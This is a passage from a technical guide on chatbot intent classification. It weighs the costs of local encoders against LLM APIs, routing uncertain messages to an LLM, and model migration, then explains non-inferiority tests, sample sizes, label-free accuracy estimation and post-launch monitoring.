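| Equal accuracy, free local serving | 8.0 million |
| Local serving costs $33 per million requests | 9.2 million |
| Own server at $137 a month, one million requests a month | 17.8 million |
| Own server at $137 a month, 100,000 requests a month | never |
| Free serving, classifier one point more accurate, 10 cents per error | 1.6 million |
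| Free serving, classifier one point less accurate, 10 cents per error | never |

Local serving is cheap if the server is busy. Valdes Gonzalez ran encoders on rented cloud processors for $5 to $33 per million requests, compared with $192 to $2,702 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The encoder figures assume the server always has a message to process. At the same rates, keeping one server running all month costs about $137, regardless of traffic, while a company with 100,000 requests a month would pay only $25 for the LLM. But one server can handle several small deployments, which makes local serving competitive again.

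The encoders also took much longer in these tests than the 2.4 milliseconds that Rodrigues and Vas measured, because Valdes Gonzalez timed the whole exchange over the network. Typical response times were 98 to 206 milliseconds on the shorter texts. On long film reviews, RoBERTa took 622 milliseconds and GPT-4o took 345.

The price of an LLM request depends on the model and the prompt's length, and prices change quickly. Basu calculated about $0.09 per thousand requests with GPT-4o mini. At that price, recovering the $2,000 would take 22 million requests. At the highest price in Valdes Gonzalez's tests, from January 2026, it would take 740,000. A company can estimate its own break-even point by repeating the calculation with its own prompt and current prices.

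Errors can easily cost more than processing. Suppose one wrong answer in 50 leads to a $5 call with a human agent, so an error costs 10 cents on average. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth 0.1 cents per request, or four times the LLM's price. A difference of a quarter of a point would offset that price entirely, and few test sets are large enough to measure a difference that small.

The same arithmetic shows how many labels are worth buying. At 20 cents each, ten labeled examples for each Banking77 intent would cost $154, and the other 9,233 labels in the training set would cost another $1,847. Casanueva and colleagues' frozen encoders scored 85.2% with ten examples per intent and 93.4% with the whole training set. If each error costs 10 cents, that 8.2-point gain saves 0.82 cents per request, so the extra labels pay for themselves after about 225,000 requests. A busy bank might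 receive that many in a few weeks, but a small shop with 5,000 a month would need almost four years, and its intents would probably have changed by then.

Testing adds to the fixed cost of either option. At 20 cents per label, labeling 500 test messages costs $100, and a company that serves five user groups needs a test set for each. A company that uses an LLM must rerun the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the provider changes the model.

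The upkeep of an LLM-based intent system is easy to overlook. A trained classifier stays the same until the company changes it, but providers shut down old LLMs. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications moved to replacements. Among migrations after a shutdown, human reviewers found that something broke in 63% of those involving Anthropic's models, 29% involving Google's and 19% involving OpenAI's. About 8% of all confirmed migrations involved a failure with no visible error. For example, one app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An intent system that falls back on a default intent when the LLM doesn't respond could fail in the same way.

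*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose product relies on LLMs, moved to new models. The first move took a couple of months, and a set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts later cut this to a couple of weeks. If two weeks of an engineer's time cost $5,000, the same money would pay for 20 million requests at $0.25 per thousand. Moving a single intent prompt should take far less time than moving Tursio's whole product.

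### Sending only the hard requests to an LLM

A company can also run a cheap classifier on every message and pass only the uncertain ones to an LLM, which Chen and colleagues describe as a response to the expense of running LLMs at scale. If r is the share passed on, then:

price per request = classifier's price + r × LLM's price

accuracy = (1 − r) × classifier's accuracy on the messages it keeps + r × LLM's accuracy on the rest

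If a fifth of messages go to the LLM, its cost falls from $0.25 to $0.05 per thousand requests. At the response times Rodrigues and Vas measured, four in five users would get an answer almost immediately, and the rest would wait about a second.

Passing on the messages a classifier is least confident about doesn't automatically improve accuracy, because they are harder than average. In one of Basu's tests on MASSIVE, SetFit kept the 88.0% of messages it was most confident about and got 95.4% of them right. Its accuracy on all messages was 92.4%, so it must have been right on about 70% of the rest. The LLM in Basu's tests scored 68.8% on the whole dataset, so passing it the harder messages would probably have gained nothing.

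Zaera and colleagues tested routing with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and Llama 3.1-8B. Their system measures how poorly a message's vector can be rebuilt from patterns in the training data. If the mismatch is above a threshold, the LLM chooses among DistilBERT's three likeliest intents or rejects the message. Lower thresholds pass on more messages. These are the F1 scores:

| Messages passed to the LLM | Own assistant, untuned LLM | Own assistant, tuned LLM | Three Indian companies, untuned | Three Indian companies, tuned |
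|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.607 | 0.722 |
| Moderate number | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Many | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.628 | 0.761 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 | 0.623 | 0.757 |

On the company's own messages, the tuned LLM scored about the same no matter how many it received, so passing it only a few gets nearly all of the benefit. The untuned LLM did worse the more it received. DistilBERT was already good on these messages, and the untuned LLM often replaced its right answers with wrong ones.

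The three Indian companies' results are a reason to pass more messages to the LLM. With Curekart's chatbot, the system passed on between 40% and 88% of the supported messages that DistilBERT had misclassified, depending on the threshold. At the strictest setting, most of those mistakes never reached the LLM. Zaera and colleagues report no response times, although speed is one of their main arguments for routing.

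Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) had already tested routing on the same three companies in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*. In the scores that Zaera and colleagues quote, a small classifier alone averaged 0.673, Claude 3 Haiku alone averaged 0.745, and the two combined averaged 0.725. Routing therefore kept about 70% of the LLM's advantage over the small classifier. According to Rodrigues and Vas, this kind of routing takes about half as long to respond as the LLM alone.

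Basu proposes a longer chain of five steps, from stored templates up to an expensive agent, and estimates that it would cut one user's monthly bill from $31.72 to $0.80. The estimate assumes that the three cheapest steps handle 85% of requests. But on Basu's own set of 20 broad intents, SetFit reached 84.8% accuracy only when it handled just the easiest 16.4% of messages. A user with similar messages would probably save much less.

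### What companies chose

Zaera and colleagues work at Telepathy Labs, which runs the DistilBERT classifier in an assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. The company has a fairly stable list of 42 intents and plenty of past messages to label. The researchers concluded that, on this data, tuning on the company's own labels was still better than prompting alone.

Rodrigues and Vas reached the opposite conclusion for their voice platform, whose customers usually have few or no labels. They recommend prompting an LLM in that setting and using a fine-tuned encoder when the list of intents is stable and labels are plentiful. For noisy phone lines, they suggest a fast classifier with an LLM as backup, though they didn't test that combination. He et al. took a middle route for J&T Express's parcel queries and fine-tuned small LLMs that the company could run itself.

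These teams also disagree about upkeep. According to Zaera and colleagues, Arora and colleagues considered fine-tuning an LLM impractical because of the work needed to develop and maintain it. Zaera and colleagues argue that a company can update its intents without tuning the LLM again, since the LLM reads their descriptions from the prompt. Their test with Curekart's descriptions supports this. However, the LLM chooses only among intents proposed by the DistilBERT classifier, which has a fixed list, so the company would have to retrain DistilBERT before the system could recognise a new intent.

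## How to test whether retraining is needed

Before making any of these repairs, a team can run its existing classifier on messages from the new users and measure how much worse it does. For this test, the team needs to label a few hundred messages and decide in advance how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

### Building the test

The team should first write down what has changed, because some changes require retraining whatever a test would show, such as a new intent for a classification head or a familiar message that now needs a different answer. Testing is most useful when the intents keep their meaning and only the topic, language or phrasing is new.

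The test messages should come from the new users, since translated test sets can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Before launch, a team can take messages from emails and calls that staff already handle, or run a small pilot in which people answer the requests. Recordings should go through the same speech recogniser as live calls.

For J&T Express's parcel queries, He and colleagues had two annotators per language check the labels. The annotators agreed on 95% of the queries they both labelled, and a third expert settled the rest. The 5% disagreement is as large as the loss many teams are looking for. If annotators know the old users' language well but struggle with the new users' dialect, their labelling mistakes will look like classifier errors. He and colleagues also removed malformed queries and queries with no clear intent. A team testing a live system should keep these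 and report them separately, because customers will keep sending them.

The team then needs a sample of the same size from the old deployment, labelled at the same time and by the same rules. An old test score is a poor substitute because it may come from cleaner messages.

An overall score can hide a large drop in performance for a small group, as with false alarms among dialect speakers, so each group that matters needs its own sample. Individual intents are harder to test, because an intent that makes up 2% of requests appears only about nine times in 445 messages. The team can collect extra examples of the intents where mistakes do the most harm, such as a stolen card, and leave these extras out of the overall score.

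It also helps to record separately whether the right intent ranked first and whether the system acted on it. If the right intent still ranks first as often as before but the system acts on it less often, the threshold is probably the problem. The team should try the repair that takes the least work first, following the order in the previous section. It should choose the repair using messages from some speakers and test it on messages from the others, because a threshold tuned on a set of messages looks better on those messages than on new ones.

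### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

If a classifier gets 90 of 100 old messages right and 84 of 100 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the error rate may have risen from 10% to as much as 25%.

A non-significant result is consistent with both equal performance and too little data (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026). *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed it from a non-significant result. Abro and colleagues made the same mistake with non-native speakers, whose failure rate could have been six points higher. Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of their five best models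 on 500 MASSIVE messages, but concluded only that this dataset alone can't rank the models reliably.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new accuracy is worse by at least some margin Δ, and requires evidence against it:

H₀: new accuracy ≤ old accuracy − Δ

H₁: new accuracy > old accuracy − Δ

With n independent messages per group, p_old and p_new as the measured accuracies and L = p_old − p_new as the measured loss, the classifier passes if:

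L + 1.645 × SE < Δ, where SE = √{[p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / n}

The value 1.645 makes this a one-sided 5% test, so a classifier whose true loss equals the margin passes about one time in 20. In the example, SE is 4.7 points and the upper limit on the loss is 6 + 7.8 = 13.8 points, so the classifier fails if the margin is five points. Failing doesn't prove that it has lost five points, since it might have passed with a larger sample.

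The team should set the margin before looking at the results, ideally based on what errors cost. At 10 cents per error and 100,000 requests a month, a five-point loss in accuracy costs $500 a month. A safety filter needs separate margins for misses and false alarms.

If people can't agree on a margin, the team can report the smallest one the classifier would have passed, which is 13.8 points here. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses this approach. It had more than 11,000 trials, so even a difference far too small to matter could be statistically significant.

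### How many messages to label

The approximate number of messages per group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (Δ − L)²

Here the accuracies and L are the true values the team expects. For a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the expected values are right, z₂ is 0.842. If accuracy is 90% in both deployments and the margin is five points:

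n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 445

*artbin*, a sample-size program for clinical trials, gives 457 for the same case because it uses a slightly different test.

The formula assumes that every message is independent, but messages from the same person tend to succeed or fail together. With m messages per speaker and a correlation of ρ between them, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten messages per speaker and a correlation of 0.05 give 1.45, so the test needs about 645 messages per group:

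| Margin | True loss | Independent messages per group | Ten messages per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 111 | 161 |
| 5 points | 0 | 445 | 645 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 1,344 | 1,948 |
| 3 points | 0 | 1,237 | 1,793 |

A small true loss greatly increases the number of messages the test needs, even when the loss is acceptable. Recruiting more people and taking fewer messages from each reduces that number. With two messages per speaker instead of ten, the test needs about 467 messages instead of 645, but from about 234 people instead of 65.

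Ignoring the correlation can make the results badly misleading. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated tests with 100 to 300 observations per person or other cluster. When observations within a cluster were strongly correlated, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time often did so only 20% to 40% of the time. Few chatbot tests are that extreme. For accuracy, their corrected standard error works out as:

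SE = √[sum over speakers of (number right − number of messages × overall accuracy)²] / total messages

If overall accuracy is 90%, a speaker with six correct classifications out of ten adds (6 − 9)² = 9 to the sum. The team calculates the SE for each deployment, squares the two SEs, adds them and takes the square root to get the SE for the non-inferiority test. The team doesn't need to know ρ, but it needs enough speakers. With 50 clusters, some of Hong and colleagues' corrected intervals were still slightly too narrow.

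### Harder messages or a worse fit

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% in the old deployment to 78% in the new one. Retraining may recover very little of this if the new customers' messages are vaguer and any classifier would struggle with them. To find out, the team can train a second classifier on messages from the new deployment and run both on the same new test set. If the second one scores 81%, then:

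- observed drop: 90 − 78 = 12 points
- what retraining could recover: 81 − 78 = 3 points
- harder messages: 90 − 81 = 9 points

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, made this comparison for more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks. Large observed drops often came from harder data. In question answering, RoBERTa's worst observed drop was 6.0 points, but training on the new domain would have recovered at most 2.5 points in any shift. In sentiment analysis, the worst observed drop was 13.9 points, but the worst recoverable loss was 19.8. A classifier applied to easier messages can keep its old score and still do much worse than one trained on them.

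The Wolof results in INJONGO clearly support retraining, because the same encoder did far better with local labels than with English ones.

Training the second classifier requires the labels the team hoped to avoid collecting, and with too few of them, the comparison will underestimate how much accuracy retraining could recover. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested a simple classifier on 28 African-language tasks. A few hundred labels gave most of the possible performance on news topics, but tweet sentiment needed thousands. A team can check whether it has enough labels by training on half of them and then on all of them. If accuracy is still rising, retraining could probably recover more than the comparison suggests.

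The team should also try training on old and new messages together. In the African tests, adding other languages' data raised macro-F1 by up to 0.4 when the target language had a few dozen labeled examples, but lowered performance once it had a few hundred.

Because both classifiers answer the same messages, the comparison needs fewer of them. Let b be the share that only the new classifier gets right and c the share that only the old one gets right. To detect an improvement, the team needs about:

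n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 6% and c is 3%, this gives about 612 messages. Testing the classifiers on separate samples, with accuracies of 90% and 87%, would take about 1,395 messages per sample. Both figures assume that the messages are independent.

Sometimes a team has enough labels to test a classifier but not to train one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to find the cause of a drop in that situation. They train a separate model to tell old inputs from new ones, and give the most weight to inputs it can't confidently place, which are common to both deployments. In an invented example, the intent classifier's error rates might be:

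| | All messages | Messages common to both |
|---|---|---|
| Old deployment | 10% | 12% |
| New deployment | 22% | 13% |

Of the 12-point rise, the first two points (10% to 12%) come from a larger share of messages that were already hard, so giving those more weight in training may help. The next point (12% to 13%) comes from familiar messages that now need different answers. If this part were large, the classifier would need new labels or extra information, such as the customer's country. The last nine points (13% to 22%) come from messages that were rare or absent before, and the remedy is to collect and label more of them. With a few hundred messages, these are rough estimates, and the one-point part could easily be chance.

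### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to avoid labelling the new messages at all. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the classifier's confidence. On labelled old messages, they find the cut-off t at which the share of messages below t equals the error rate. Then:

estimated new error = share of new messages with confidence below t

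Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy on new messages from the classifier's confidence scores. If the classifier gets 10% of old messages wrong, and 10% of all old messages have a confidence below 0.62, the cut-off t is 0.62. If 18% of new messages fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This cut-off is separate from the threshold at which the system acts.

The estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 to 18 points on images of object types missing from the training data. A new dialect or product line may be more like the second case.

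Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. When familiar words need a different answer, as "charge" does at the scooter-hire firm, the classifier's confidence stays the same, so you can't detect the change from unlabelled messages.

Another approach is to measure how often separately trained classifiers agree. The simplest version uses the rate of disagreement between two classifiers as an estimate of the error rate. This estimate was off by about 18 points on the Amazon reviews. Classifiers built on the same pretrained network may well make the same mistakes, which the disagreement rate would miss.

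*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a better version, based on a pattern that holds for many neural networks:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching position on a normal curve. The team can measure agreement without labels, so it can find a and b from the second equation and use them in the first. For example, if a is 1 and agreement falls from 92% to 84%, b is −0.41, and an old accuracy of 90% gives an estimated new accuracy of 81%.

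*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapted this to fine-tuned models. The method requires at least three classifiers, and their heads must start from different random weights, because reordering the training data doesn't make the classifiers different enough. When GPT-2 and OPT models were moved between two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, the estimates were still off by an average of 11.7% of the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is about nine points, too much for a test with a five-point margin. The 2022 paper doesn't claim the pattern is universal, but a team can check without labels whether the agreement rates fall on a line.

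Most of these methods rely only on the model under test, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that this becomes less reliable as the data shift, because the model's predictions become biased. Estimates can also miss changes that aren't visible in the data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a standard correction for visible changes overestimated how well language models would do on altered maths problems. The error was larger when the problem's logic had changed than when only details such as the numbers had.

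Rare intents are also difficult because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) got better performance estimates by calibrating each class separately, though they tested this only on images.

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) combine label-free estimates with a non-inferiority test. They train a small model that uses signals such as confidence to predict whether the classifier is right, then compare its average prediction on old and new data. In tests on satellite images, the method never approved a classifier that had lost more than three points of accuracy. But it assumes that the predictions stay calibrated, and it isn't designed for a new mix of intents. Their only test on text used data from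 the same source as the training data.

A small labelled sample can correct the margin:

corrected margin = Δ + (estimated − true accuracy, old) − (estimated − true accuracy, new)

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% for the old deployment, which is correct, and 88% for the new one, where the true figure is 84%. Correcting for the four-point overestimate shrinks a five-point margin to one point (5 + 0 − 4 = 1). The estimated two-point loss now fails the test, which is the right result because the true loss is six points. With only 100 labelled messages, however, the 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. A team with enough labels to make the correction precise could measure the accuracy directly.

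### Monitoring after launch

A good result before launch may not last, and sometimes it was inaccurate from the start. Cai and colleagues cite a sepsis-risk model, used by hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse in practice than its vendor had claimed.

A live chatbot produces some warning signs without any labelling:

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
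| Fallback rate (share of messages with no match) | Messages the classifier is unsure about | Confident wrong answers |
| Rephrasing (the same request again in other words) | Some confident wrong answers | People who give up after one try |
| Handovers to staff | Requests the system couldn't complete | People who don't know they can ask for a person |

Each signal can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Raising the threshold increases the fallback rate, and closing the call centre at weekends reduces handovers. It is therefore better to compare user groups over the same period, and to track the mix of predicted intents alongside these rates.

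People who give up are the hardest to monitor, because they stop producing data. Imagine 1,000 new customers who each make one request a month. The classifier can't understand the phrasing of 200 of them, and each month 60% of those it fails leave for good:

| Month | Customers still using the chatbot | Failed requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |
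| 3 | 832 | 32 | 3.8% |

The failure rate falls by four-fifths although the classifier hasn't improved. If the company also retrains on these logs, it will have fewer and fewer examples of the phrasing the classifier most needs to learn.

To notice this, the company has to follow everyone who started in the first month, including those who left, and compare how many in each group come back. It can also check whether people phoned soon after using the chatbot. When a conversation stops, the customer may have got an answer or given up, so someone needs to read a random sample of these conversations rather than count them all as successes.

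A small random sample of labelled messages each month catches high-confidence errors that the automatic signals miss. But frequent checks produce false alarms. A company that tests five user groups every month runs 60 tests a year, and at the 5% level about three will indicate a drop where there is none. Pouget and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

If a team keeps adding messages and repeating a non-inferiority test until the classifier passes, each attempt is another chance to approve a bad classifier. Sequential methods such as O'Brien–Fleming allow repeated testing by setting a stricter standard for the early tests.
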